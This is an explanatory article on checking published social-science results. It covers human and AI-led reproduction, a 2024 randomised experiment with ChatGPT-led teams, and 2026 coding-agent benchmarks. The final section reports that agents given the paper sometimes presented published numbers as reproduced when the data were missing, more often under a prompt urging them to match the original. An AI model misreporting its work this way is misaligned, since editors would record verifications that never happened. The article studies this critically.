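# Where AI-led checking of research still needs people, and how to divide the work

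## What does checking a published result involve?

Research checking means going back to the data and code behind a published finding to see whether the finding holds. In economics and political science, this work is now organised. Some leading journals make authors share their files, some employ a data editor who reruns the code before publication, and researchers meet at one-day events to check recent papers. Since 2024 researchers have also tried giving the work to AI, first to chatbots and later to agents, which are language models that can read files, write and run code, and act on the results over many steps. It is hard to say in general how much of the job people can hand over, because the tasks vary widely, from reproducing a number that anyone can look up in the paper to forming an opinion.

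### An invented study

Suppose two economists publish a paper claiming that a training programme raises wages by 5%. The programme ran in 40 of 80 towns. The economists have data on 4,000 workers, 50 from each town, and every sampled worker in a programme town took the course. They fit a regression, a formula that predicts one variable from several others:

log wage = a + b × trained + c × age + d × schooling + error

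"Trained" is 1 for workers who took the course and 0 for the rest. The regression coefficient of interest, b, is the difference in log wage between trained and untrained workers of the same age and schooling. The estimate is 0.050, which the economists write as "5%" because a small difference in logarithms is nearly the same as a percentage difference. Age and schooling are control variables. Trained workers may be older or better educated than the others, and without the controls b would include part of the wage difference due to age and schooling.

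The standard error next to the coefficient, 0.020, measures how much b would typically vary if the economists repeatedly drew new samples. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero. The p-value, here about 0.01, is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if the programme had no effect. Social scientists conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which in a large sample means the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

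The 4,000 workers are not independent observations, because workers in the same town share employers and a local economy, and the programme came to whole towns at once. The standard error of 0.020 ignores this, and clustering by town allows for it. If the unexplained parts of wages for two workers in the same town have a correlation of ρ, and each town contributes m workers, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 50, a correlation of only 0.026 more than doubles the variance and raises the standard error from 0.020 to 0.030. The coefficient is still 0.050, but p is now about 0.10, so the result is no longer significant.

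### Reproduction, re-implementation, robustness and replication

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) distinguishes them mainly by whether a check uses the original data (reproducibility) or new data (replicability).

To reproduce the training study, a checker runs the economists' code on their data to see whether it gives 0.050 again. Dreber and Johannesson call this computational reproducibility. In a re-implementation, the checker uses the same data but writes new code from the paper's description. They call this recreate reproducibility, a term that also covers the harder case in which the checker has to rebuild the data set from its original source. A robustness check uses the same data but changes one reasonable choice, such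 as the list of control variables. A multiverse analysis extends this to every combination of defensible choices. A replication needs new workers. It is direct if the design and analysis stay the same, and conceptual if the checker tests the same hypothesis in a different way.

A paper can pass one of these checks and fail another. If a line of the economists' code mislabels some of the towns, rerunning that code will give 0.050 every time, but someone who writes new code from the paper's description will probably get a different number. Neither check shows whether the programme would work in another country.

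### The job, step by step

A full check on the original data runs through eight steps. They differ in whether there is anything to hold the checker's answer against.

| Step | What the checker can compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the paper, data and code | The list of files that the analysis needs |
| 2. Rerun the code | Whether it runs to the end |
| 3. Compare the output with the paper | The published numbers |
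| 4. Read the code for errors | Nothing, unless someone already knows the errors |
| 5. Propose robustness checks | Nothing except other specialists' opinions |
| 6. Run the checks | A second analyst's run of the same specification |
| 7. Judge how serious each problem is | Nothing except other specialists' opinions |
| 8. Report | The original authors' reply |

(A specification is one complete set of analysis choices: sample, variables, model, standard errors.)

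For the training study, the first three steps mostly take patience. The checker downloads the replication package (the folder of data and code that the economists posted), repairs file paths, installs missing software and checks whether 0.050 and 0.020 appear in the output. A re-implementation is also compared with a published number, but an exact match is hard to achieve because few papers describe every choice. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a re-implemented table with the original cell by cell, looking at the sign, the percentage gap and, for coefficients, the gap divided by the original standard error. A re-implementation that gave 0.046 would be off by 8%, or a fifth of a standard error, and few people would call that a failure.

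The checker also reads the code to look for coding errors, which are mistakes in preparing or analysing the data, or mismatches between the code and the paper. For example, she might notice that two programme towns are labelled "untrained", but only if she knows from the paper's appendix which towns took part. Proving the error is much easier than finding it. She corrects the labels and reruns the code, and the coefficient moves from 0.050 to 0.052. But her report won't show the errors she missed, so if it lists none, readers can't tell whether there were none to find or she read carelessly.

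Proposing robustness checks has no answer key either, though people have tried to set standards. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, an experiment in which 103 teams checked papers with or without AI, counted a proposal as good only if its purpose and execution were clear, it was feasible, the original authors had not already done it, and it bore on the credibility of the empirical strategy. They did not accept a comparison of subgroups, such as men and women, as a robustness check at all. For the training study the checker settles on four changes and runs each of them separately:

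| Change | Coefficient | Standard error | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published result) | 0.050 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Add the wage before the programme as a control | 0.042 | 0.019 | Yes |
| Drop the top 1% of earners | 0.038 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Cluster standard errors by town | 0.050 | 0.030 | No |
| Use weekly earnings in place of the hourly wage | 0.026 | 0.022 | No |

Dreber and Johannesson propose several ways to summarise such a table. Their significance indicator is the share of checks that are still significant in the original direction, here two of four, or 50%. Their relative effect size is the average coefficient across the checks divided by the published one, here 0.039 / 0.050, or 78%. To calculate their robustness ratio, the checker squares each new coefficient's distance from the original, averages the squares, takes the square root and divides by the original standard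 error. This gives 0.014 / 0.020, or 0.7, so the choice of specification moves the estimate by less than one standard error.

The 50% figure doesn't settle how seriously the checks undermine the economists' result, because it weights every check equally and some matter more than others. Because the programme arrived town by town, many economists would regard clustering by town as the correct calculation, not an optional variation. On that view, the paper never had a significant result, and the two rows marked "Yes" don't count in its favour, since they don't cluster either. The weekly-earnings row is weaker evidence because earnings depend on hours as well as wages, and the economists could fairly reply that their claim was about wages.

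Fixed categories are of limited help in judging how serious an error is. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues class a coding error as major if it could in theory affect the claim, which includes any error in the dependent variable (the outcome, here the wage) or the independent variable (here, training). By that rule, mislabelling the two towns is a major error, even though correcting it slightly strengthens the claim. The rule suits an experiment because it is easy to apply consistently, but it doesn't measure what matters to a reader of the paper, which is how far the error changes what the authors may claim.

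The last step is to write a report, which the checker should ideally send to the economists first. They may know things that aren't in the files, such as that the survey recorded working hours badly.

### What human checkers find

The evidence on how well people check published results comes largely from the Institute for Replication, a research network that recruits teams to recheck recent papers. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers the network's first 110 articles, 79 from economics and 31 from political science. All were published in 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code.

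In the study by Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, teams reproduced more than 85% of the claims. They counted a failure when data or code were incomplete, the code would not run, or the results came out different, but not when the only problem was a broken file path or a missing software package. The rate is high by historical standards. Dreber and Johannesson recall that in 1986 Dewald, Thursby and Anderson sought the data and code for 54 macroeconomics papers and reproduced two. Sharing has improved a great deal since then, but the choice of journals also affects the rate, and Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues warn that theirs may be an optimistic upper bound. *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, by Pérignon, Akmansoy and colleagues, found that reproducibility was lower for more complex code and that researchers were strongly overconfident about whether their own work would reproduce.

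The robustness results are less comfortable. When teams changed a reasonable analytical choice, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The rate depended heavily on what they changed:

| What the team changed | Share still significant, same direction |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% |
| Main independent variable | 78% |
| Method for standard errors and tests, such as clustering | 74% |
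| Sample | 64% |
| Dependent variable | 45% |

The last figure rests on only 96 reanalyses, all in economics. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the published size, but many results were no longer statistically significant. These losses were not concentrated in a few bad papers. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues found that the average article lost significance in 29% of its tests, while only three articles lost it in all of them.

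The 72% reflects both the papers and who checked them. Six groups of analysts independently examined what went along with robustness, and their clearest finding was that teams with more coding experience found lower robustness. The project's own interpretation is that experienced checkers notice more. Most teams chose which paper to check, and the less experienced teams more often chose one because they doubted it, which is evidence against the explanation that experienced teams picked weaker papers. Perhaps experienced teams ran harsher checks, since every team was free to run whatever it thought reasonable. An AI system that finds more results robust than people do may therefore just be a less demanding checker. *A Protocol for Structured Robustness Reproductions and Replicability Assessments* (Ankel-Peters, Brodeur and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common procedure, which would at least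 make two checkers' results easier to compare.

The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Many had no effect on the conclusions. Serious errors included large-scale duplication of observations, a main treatment variable mislabeled for many or all observations, and code that used a different estimator from the one in the article. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because teams will have missed some errors and because only about 30% of the packages included the raw data and the code that cleaned it. Teams that receive only the cleaned data can't see mistakes made during cleaning.

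About 95% of the original authors the institute contacted responded. Around two-thirds of the checkers thought the exchange had improved their report, often because the authors clarified a variable or a procedure. Some disagreement remained after mediation for 23% of the articles.

### What a check costs

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues estimate that reproducing one study costs about $365 on average across ten leading economics journals, and that the American Economic Association's data-editor activities cost about $750 per article. The $365 figure comes from *The Economics of Research Reproducibility* (Colliard, Hurlin and Pérignon, 2022), which estimates that reaching the highest level of reproducibility "could cost" that much per paper. That wording sounds more like a projection than an observed average. A later version, *The Economics of Computational Reproducibility* (Hurlin, Colliard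 and Pérignon, 2024), argues that journals could halve the cost of verifying accepted papers by coordinating with one another.

Both figures concern reproducibility, the part of the job where the result can be compared with a published number. The institute's teams also checked for errors and robustness, and Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues report that they spent an average of 13 active days per article. The standard deviation was 24 days, so a few very long checks probably pull the average up and a typical team needed less. Even so, $750 over 13 days is under $60 a day for a whole team. At an assumed $300 a day, a single researcher would cost $3,900 for 13 days.

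## What happened when 103 teams checked papers with and without AI?

In 2024 the Institute for Replication ran a randomised experiment on using AI to check research. It put 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published paper, with its data and code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT however they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead the work. Teams assisted by ChatGPT did about as well as teams without it on most tasks, but found fewer than half as many major errors. Teams led by ChatGPT did much worse on almost everything.

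The paper on the experiment, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 28 May 2026, eighteen months after the last event. The main ChatGPT models in the experiment were GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The authors write that expert human judgment "currently remains indispensable", but their evidence is from 2024.

### Teams, papers and tasks

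The organisers held seven one-day events between February and November 2024, the first as a pilot. Participants ranged from master's students to professors, and all knew Stata or R, the two statistical programs used in the papers. Everyone became a co-author of the resulting paper regardless of how well their team did, and no one was paid.

At each event the organisers first drew teams of about three people at random, keeping Stata users with Stata users and online participants with one another. They then assigned each team at random to one of three arms:

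| Arm | Teams | Researchers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | 92 | No AI tools |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 93 | ChatGPT without restriction, but no other AI tool |
| AI-led | 35 | 103 | ChatGPT does the work, and the team may not read the paper, code or data |

The study assigned ChatGPT use at random, so keen or skilled users couldn't put themselves in the AI groups, as they would in a survey of ordinary practice.

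The twelve papers came from leading journals in economics, political science, psychology and behavioural science. Their subjects included electricity pricing, housing discrimination, terrorism and the game show *The Price Is Right*. Each event used one paper with Stata code and one with R code, and a few papers were used at two events. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), an early account of the experiment, explains that the papers were chosen because the institute had already checked them and knew of errors it had not yet made public. The errors were the original authors' own mistakes. Had they been public, ChatGPT could have repeated a published criticism without finding anything in the code.

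The organisers deliberately chose papers whose packages contained errors for the teams to find and were clear enough for the teams' answers to be graded. Three of the organisers had also reproduced the selected results before the events, changing little more than file paths, so a team that failed to reproduce them couldn't blame the paper.

At 9 a.m. each team received the article, its online appendix and the replication package. Teams that took part after the pilot also received a screenshot of the table or figure to reproduce. Each team had to reproduce a few results central to the paper's claims, report any coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks that the original authors had not done. The tasks did not depend on one another, so a team could look for errors in code it had failed to run. Teams logged their findings and times and could leave when they thought they had finished.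 Those in the two AI arms took an hour of compulsory ChatGPT training beforehand and handed over their ChatGPT conversations afterwards.

### What "AI-led" meant in 2024

The AI-led arm comes closest to testing whether AI can check papers alone, though under unusual rules. AI-led teams could not read the article or look at the data or code. They uploaded everything they could to ChatGPT, along with a picture of the results to reproduce, and could ask it for a summary of the article. They then had to ask ChatGPT to run the analysis in its built-in tool. If that failed, they could run code in Stata or R on their own computers, but only code that ChatGPT had provided. They could fix file paths and software settings themselves.

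ChatGPT's built-in tool ran Python, but the papers used Stata or R. Suppose an AI-led team had received the invented training study from the previous section, with its analysis in Stata. ChatGPT could read the Stata script but not run it, so it would have to translate the script into Python or leave the team to run it in Stata. If Stata then stopped with an error, someone would have to paste the message into the chat, run the new code ChatGPT wrote, and repeat this for the next error. If ChatGPT's code dropped half of the 4,000 workers from the data, the team might not notice, because no one on it had read how many workers the study had.

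Translating Stata code into Python also introduces errors. Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number, so a command to keep workers earning above a certain wage also keeps those with no recorded wage. The obvious Python equivalent drops them. ChatGPT could therefore produce a different coefficient even with a correct reading of the paper.

The models improved a little during the year. Teams at the first two events had GPT-4, and teams from June onward also had GPT-4o. At the last three events, teams could also use o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. According to Brodeur and colleagues, it was of little use to AI-led teams because it couldn't process files. ChatGPT also limited spreadsheets to about 50 megabytes, so teams couldn't simply upload a large data set.

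The published paper calls the AI-led arm "proto-agentic". A modern agent runs a script, reads the error message and tries again, but in this arm people carried code and messages back and forth and weren't supposed to apply their own judgement to them.

### Reproducing the published numbers

A reproduction counted as successful if the team ran the original authors' code and obtained numbers in line with the article's.

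| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Average minutes taken, successful teams only | 82 | 93 | 180 |

The organisers also compared the groups in a regression that adjusts for the event, the software, team size, the members' academic positions and whether they attended in person. After these adjustments, the AI-led rate was 59 percentage points below the human-only rate, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences compatible with the data) runs from 41 to 77 points.

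The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is less precise. The adjusted difference is only 2 points, but the interval runs from 14 points worse with ChatGPT to 11 points better. Nearly all the human-only teams succeeded, so ChatGPT could not have raised the success rate much. The AI-assisted teams were also no faster.

The times in the table make the AI-led arm look faster than it was, because they leave out the 22 teams that never finished. Counting every unsuccessful team at the full seven hours gives averages of about 100 minutes for human-only teams, 120 for AI-assisted teams and 330 for AI-led teams. Some teams will have left early, so these averages overstate the time worked, but they give a better idea of how long an editor would have waited for a result.

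*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* suggests that the AI-led teams' 37% success rate could make AI useful for screening papers when human review costs too much. This is plausible for the successes, because if the authors' code produces the published number, it hardly matters who ran it. But the failures didn't identify irreproducible results, since every selected result was reproducible, and three of the organisers had already obtained the results that the 22 unsuccessful AI-led teams failed to reproduce.

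An editor could therefore learn very little from a failed run. Suppose that 15% of papers do not reproduce, which is roughly the upper limit in the institute's study of 110 articles, and that AI-led checks fail on all of those papers and, as they did here, on 63% of the papers that do reproduce. Out of 1,000 papers, the checks would fail on 150 that do not reproduce and about 534 that do. A failure would raise the probability of a real problem from 15% to only 22%, and people would still have to check all 684 papers.

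The AI-led procedure did not save labour either. Teams of two or three researchers worked with ChatGPT for an average of three hours to do what human-only teams did in less than half the time. According to the published paper, there was no clear cost saving, but a developed system could run many attempts in parallel under cheaper supervision. At most events in 2024, the gap between human-only and AI-led teams exceeded 50 percentage points, and it had narrowed slightly by the last event.

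### Finding errors

Most of the errors in these papers produced no error message when the code ran. Brodeur and colleagues describe several, including two in the paper on terrorism. The outcome in that paper was supposed to be the inverse hyperbolic sine of each country's rate of attacks, a transformation that resembles a logarithm but turns zero into zero, so the positive values in the data for countries with no attacks had to be wrong. The data also showed zero attacks for some countries in years before they joined the European Union. The source covered only member states, so those entries should have been marked "missing".

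In the housing paper, the variable for people of colour was zero both for people recorded as white and for people recorded as "other". The analysis also used city names to compare people within the same city, but misspellings and inconsistent capitals made the software treat one city as several. A checker has to know what the values should be to notice these problems.

The teams found few such errors:

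| Average per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Minutes to first major error | 111 | 130 | 153 |
| Minutes to first minor error | 142 | 140 | 158 |

(The times include only teams that found an error of that kind.)

The result in the first row most contradicts the expectation that an AI assistant helps. After adjustment, AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors than human-only teams (confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). The unadjusted difference, 0.95, is only just significant (p = 0.049). The number of errors that human-only teams found also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, well above their average, so a few teams that found many errors must account for much of the lead.

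The difference between Stata and R teams is another reason for caution. Stata teams found significantly more major errors than R teams, and the human-only Stata teams found the most. Perhaps ChatGPT distracted people from Stata code that it couldn't run. But the Stata teams also checked different papers with different errors, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The AI-assisted teams also had less coding experience, averaging 8.0 years against 9.4 for human-only teams and 9.7 for AI-led teams, according to the supplement to Brodeur and colleagues. The gap between the human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Still, the regression adjusts for academic position but not years of coding, and in the 110-article study, teams with more coding experience found lower robustness. Experience could explain some of the difference in major errors, though it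 would be surprising if it explained all of it.

The results for minor errors are weaker, with no statistically significant differences between arms. This contradicts the claim in the published discussion that AI-led teams found significantly fewer minor errors than either of the other arms. In the adjusted comparison between AI-led and human-only teams, the confidence interval runs from 1.03 fewer minor errors to 0.37 more for AI-led teams. The counts also changed during revision. Human-only teams found the most minor errors in the 2025 working paper, but AI-assisted teams found the most in the accepted version. The order of the arms on major errors is the same in both versions.

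AI-led teams clearly found fewer major errors than human-only teams, with an adjusted difference of 1.34 per team. It is less certain that they did worse than AI-assisted teams, because the unadjusted difference of 0.51 is significant but the adjusted one is not (p = 0.25).

The organisers also ran an exploratory analysis, outside their main planned tests, that split the errors by where they occurred. AI-assisted teams found as many errors in data preparation as human-only teams. They found about 0.6 fewer errors in the regression itself, such as a control variable that appears in the article but not in the code, though this difference was not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level (p = 0.07).

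AI-led teams were significantly behind at finding both regression errors and transcription errors, such as a coefficient of −0.034 that the article prints as 0.034. Finding a transcription error means comparing the number in the article with the one in the output, but 22 of the 35 AI-led teams had never reproduced the output, so they probably had nothing to compare.

### Errors missed and false alarms

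Since the organisers knew of errors in each paper, they could also work out what share of them every team missed. The average over all 103 teams was 84.6%. The published regression shows that the share was 4.2 percentage points higher in the AI-assisted arm than in the human-only arm, and 15.1 points higher in the AI-led arm. If h is the human-only share, then

h + (35/103) × 4.2 + (35/103) × 15.1 = 84.6

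and h is about 78%. The AI-assisted share is then about 82% and the AI-led share about 93%. These are approximations, because the regression also adjusts for other differences between teams.

Even the best arm found only 22% of the errors that the institute already knew about. The difference between human-only and AI-assisted teams was not significant on this measure, and it was small compared with the share of errors that each missed. The teams had an advantage over ordinary readers because the organisers had told them to look for errors. But they had only one day and two other tasks to do, whereas teams in the 110-article study spent an average of 13 active days on an article. Experienced people can evidently find more of these errors, since the institute already knew about them, so a team that finds nothing wrong in a day has not shown that the paper is sound.

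The organisers found no significant difference between arms in the number of false errors that teams reported, and concluded that the AI-led teams' main weakness was missing errors rather than inventing them. This seems right as a description of the teams, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to decide whether to believe a list of errors.

The same arithmetic gives about 0.7 false alarms per human-only team, 0.4 per AI-assisted team and 0.9 per AI-led team. Setting these beside the adjusted numbers of genuine errors (and assuming that the counts do not overlap) gives the share of reported errors that were false:

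| Estimated from the regressions | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known errors missed | 78% | 82% | 93% |
| Reported errors that were false | 21% | 16% | 48% |

The second row is rough because the false-alarm estimates have wide intervals. But an AI-led team could raise about as many false alarms as other teams and still produce a much less trustworthy list, because it found so few genuine errors. On these figures, someone checking an AI-led list would have thrown out about half of it.

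### Robustness checks

To count as good, a robustness check had to be clear, feasible, novel and relevant to the credibility of the empirical strategy, the four criteria from the previous section. Brodeur and colleagues give some examples of checks the organisers accepted and rejected, and the training study is another source of examples.

A proposal to "add control variables" was too vague unless it named the variable, such as each worker's wage before the programme. A check was feasible if the team could have done it with the resources at hand, even if the team ran out of time. A check that needed tax records missing from the replication package would presumably not be feasible. The organisers judged novelty by searching the article and its appendix for each proposal.

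The last criterion ruled out "bad controls", which are variables that the treatment may change. If the training course helps workers move into better occupations, a regression that controls for current occupation removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. As the only exception to the four criteria, the organisers automatically counted a check as good if the team tried to correct a major error and reran the code.

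The published paper gives the numbers of teams that proposed good checks and the shares that reported running them. Converting those shares into teams gives the last two rows here:

| | Human-only (33) | AI-assisted (35) | AI-led (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed at least one good check | 33 | 35 | 29 |
| Proposed two good checks | 29 | 30 | 22 |
| Reported running at least one good check | 31 | 33 | 20 |
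| Reported running two good checks | 26 | 28 | 16 |

The AI-led teams were best at proposing checks. Even without reading the paper, 83% of them produced at least one acceptable idea. The proposals that failed were mostly unclear or repeated something the original authors had already done. An AI-led team would have struggled to notice a repeat because only ChatGPT had read the article and the appendix.

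The AI-led teams fell further behind when they had to run the checks. Among teams that had proposed a good check, 31 of 33 in the human-only arm and 33 of 35 in the AI-assisted arm reported running at least one, compared with 20 of 29 (69%) in the AI-led arm. Of the 15 AI-led teams that ran no good check, six had never proposed one and nine had proposed one but didn't report running it, so in 2024 getting the code to work was a bigger obstacle than thinking of something to try.

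Even the figure of 20 may be too high, because it relies on the teams' own reports. Only 13 AI-led teams had reproduced the original result, so at least seven of the 20 ran a robustness check without reproducing it first. Suppose one of them had added the earlier wage to the training regression and obtained 0.042 rather than 0.050. Unless the team had first reproduced the 0.050, it couldn't tell whether the difference came from the new control variable or from a mistake in ChatGPT's version of the analysis.

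The organisers' standard for a good check was also low, as it had to be for people to apply it consistently. All 68 human-only and AI-assisted teams proposed at least one good check, so that measure couldn't have revealed a difference in quality between them. In the training study, clustering the standard errors by town overturns the result, while dropping the top 1% of earners leaves it significant. Both checks would pass, and the scoring wouldn't reward a team for choosing the one that overturns the result.

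### What the experiment left untested

The published paper describes the AI-led results as probably a lower bound on what a more developed autonomous system could do. This is hard to dispute for reproduction, because the 37% was achieved with a model that couldn't run the authors' code in its own tool, a chat window that limited file size, and researchers who were told not to look at what they were working on. In focus groups afterwards, participants described made-up lines of reasoning from ChatGPT and long rounds of debugging. The debugging, at least, would go faster if the AI could run Stata or R and read the error messages itself.

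However, some features of the experiment may have helped the AI-led teams. Their members were trained researchers who knew how to set up Stata or R and could explain a problem to ChatGPT in the right terms. The organisers also trusted them not to look at the paper or the code, and any team that did look would probably have done better. Teams weren't rewarded for performance, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a tool that kept failing. It isn't clear how these effects balance out, but they seem small compared with the 59-point gap.

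A more serious limit is the number of papers. Twelve are too few to show which kinds of research suit AI, and on average only about two teams per arm worked on each paper at each event. All twelve contained known errors, so the experiment can't show how often teams in any arm would report errors in a paper that had none. All the selected results were reproducible, so it also can't show whether an AI-led team would notice one that wasn't. ChatGPT was the only AI system the teams used.

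The experiment did not test whether teams could judge how serious an error was. The teams submitted lists of errors, and three of the organisers discussed each entry and classed it as major or minor. A team checking the training study could have reported two mislabelled towns and a missing software package, and received credit for one major and one minor error without saying which was which or whether either changed what the economists could claim. The human-only teams' lead on major errors therefore shows only that they were better at finding errors that the organisers considered important.

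## Can today's agents rerun the authors' code without help?

Today's agents usually can, if the data and code are complete. In a 2026 test on social science papers, the better of two agents correctly answered 93.4% of questions about the published results without human help. The ChatGPT-led teams of 2024 reproduced their results only 37% of the time. However, when the newer agents can read the paper but can't run the analysis, they sometimes report the published number as if they had computed it, which is harder to notice than a crash.

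### Repairing a broken package

Suppose the economists in the training study kept their data in a folder called C:/Users/Anna/wages and wrote that path into their script. On another computer the script will stop, because the folder isn't there. An agent reads the error message, finds the data file in the package, corrects the path and runs the script again. It handles each new error the same way until the script finishes or the agent gives up.

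Two studies describe what goes wrong in real packages: Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*. Typical problems and repairs include:

| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed file path | The script looks for data in D:/Dropbox | Point it to the downloaded folder |
| Missing library | An R script uses functions from a library it never loads | Install and load the library |
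| Old software version | A Python script calls a function that newer versions have dropped | Install an older version or replace the call |
| Unstated running order | One script needs a data file that another script creates | Work out the order from the files that each script reads and writes |
| Results only on screen | The script draws a figure but doesn't save it | Add a line that saves it |
| Missing software | The analysis is in Stata, which isn't installed | Translate it into R |

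Most of these repairs, such as correcting a file path, don't affect the analysis. But a replacement function can change a coefficient if it treats missing values differently, and so can a translation from Stata. Alizadeh and colleagues told one of their agents to convert Stata scripts into R, so on those papers it was partly re-implementing the analysis rather than strictly rerunning the authors' code. They told the other agent to change the original code only when strictly necessary and to log every fix, so that someone reading the log can see whether a repair changed the statistical analysis.

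### How often the agents succeed

Alizadeh and colleagues tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex). Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks based on 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In 89 of the tasks, the agent has to report a number, such as a coefficient to three decimal places. In another 87, it has to answer a question about a plot, such as which measure has the highest coefficient. Most of the rest are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an effect is significant. Ten tasks have no answer because the replication package lacks the data.

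The agents worked in a closed folder without web access. In the main test they had the data and code but not the paper, and three research assistants had removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the files. These are the averages over three runs:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks for which the agent couldn't get a result | 0% | 17.8% |

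The scores for whole papers are lower because one wrong answer fails the paper, and the average paper has about four tasks. If Claude Code's errors were spread randomly across tasks, it would get all four right with probability 0.934⁴, or 76%, which is close to the 78.0% it achieved. The same calculation for Codex gives 15%, well below its actual 35.8%, so its errors must be concentrated in certain papers, as one would expect if a package that won't run makes it fail every task in a paper.

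When Codex crashes, the user can tell that something is wrong. Claude Code never failed to produce a result, so its roughly 15 errors per run were all wrong answers that looked correct. Codex made silent errors too, in about a quarter of the answers it produced.

Codex needed more detailed instructions than Claude Code. It got only 47.2% of the tasks right with the prompt written for Claude Code, so Alizadeh and colleagues gave it a longer prompt that explained how to deal with broken paths and conflicting software versions.

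The benchmark is also easier than ordinary checking. People ran each paper's code three times beforehand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They dropped one value, for instance, because it came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. They excluded any paper whose code didn't generate at least two of its main tables or figures. The agents also received a file naming the main scripts to run and the ones to skip, which a journal's data editor often has to work out. The 93.4% therefore measures how well an agent reruns code that already works for people. It doesn't measure how many published papers would reproduce, or how well an agent handles a package that no one else could run.

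The agents probably weren't remembering the papers from their training data. When asked to guess the title, authors, journal and year from the files, Claude Code got all four right for only 11.1% of the papers, and Codex for none. Claude Code also did slightly better on papers that appeared after its training data ended (96.2%) than on earlier ones (93.3%).

Agents have improved quickly since 2024. Alizadeh and colleagues trace scores on CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of 270 tasks based on papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The best agent at first used GPT-4o and scored 19% on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 51.1% in the same framework. Claude Code and Codex now both score 100% on the benchmark's 28 social science papers, though they may have earned part of that score without rerunning any code.

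### How a copied number passes as a reproduction

CORE-Bench leaves titles and authors' names in the files. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed them and repeated the test, Claude Code's score fell from 100% of tasks to 88.9%, and Codex's fell to 76.5%. They conclude that this information had let the agents retrieve or infer answers without reproducing them. Codex had obtained a result for every task when it could see the titles and names, but failed to get one for 16.7% of tasks when it couldn't. This supports their conclusion, because titles and names don't help an agent install the software it needs to run the code. But editing the files may also have broken some of the code.

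The ten tasks in SocSci-Repro-Bench that have no answer are a more direct test. One comes from a study of people who cheat on survey questions, which used a German and an American sample, but the package contains only the German data. The agent must report what proportion of the American respondents cheated at least once, or reply "No Data" if the data are missing. Given only the data and code, both agents replied correctly to all ten tasks in every run.

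Alizadeh and colleagues then added the paper to each package. Accuracy on these ten tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex. The agents tended to take the expected figure from the paper when they should have reported that the data were missing.

The same thing could happen with the training study. Suppose the economists weren't allowed to share the wage data, and an editor asks an agent that has read the paper to reproduce the main coefficient. The agent reports 0.050, the published figure, and the editor records a perfect match, although nobody has run a regression. The editor can't tell this from the number, and would have to open the output file that is supposed to contain it or look in the log for the command that produced it.

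On the other 211 tasks, the right answer is the published number, so copying can't be detected from the scores. The reported percentages imply that Claude Code's accuracy on those tasks rose from about 93% to 96% once it had the paper. The paper may have helped it find the right table or understand a variable name, or Claude Code may have copied some answers.

In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues kept the paper in the package and added a prompt in the voice of the project's lead researcher. It asked the agents to explore other defensible approaches and to choose the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper". Here are the results with and without it:

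| Accuracy | Data and code | Paper added | Paper and prompt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, the ten without data | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, the ten without data | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Claude Code's 70.0% with the prompt should be compared with its 63.3% with the paper alone, because it had the paper in both cases. Alizadeh and colleagues instead compare it with the original 100% and attribute the fall to the prompt, but the paper alone accounts for that fall. The prompt does seem to have lowered Codex's result, from 90.0% to 60.0%. These percentages come from ten tasks repeated three times, so the difference between 63.3% and 70.0% is two answers out of 30. That is too little data to rank the agents' honesty reliably, but both reported results for data they didn't have.

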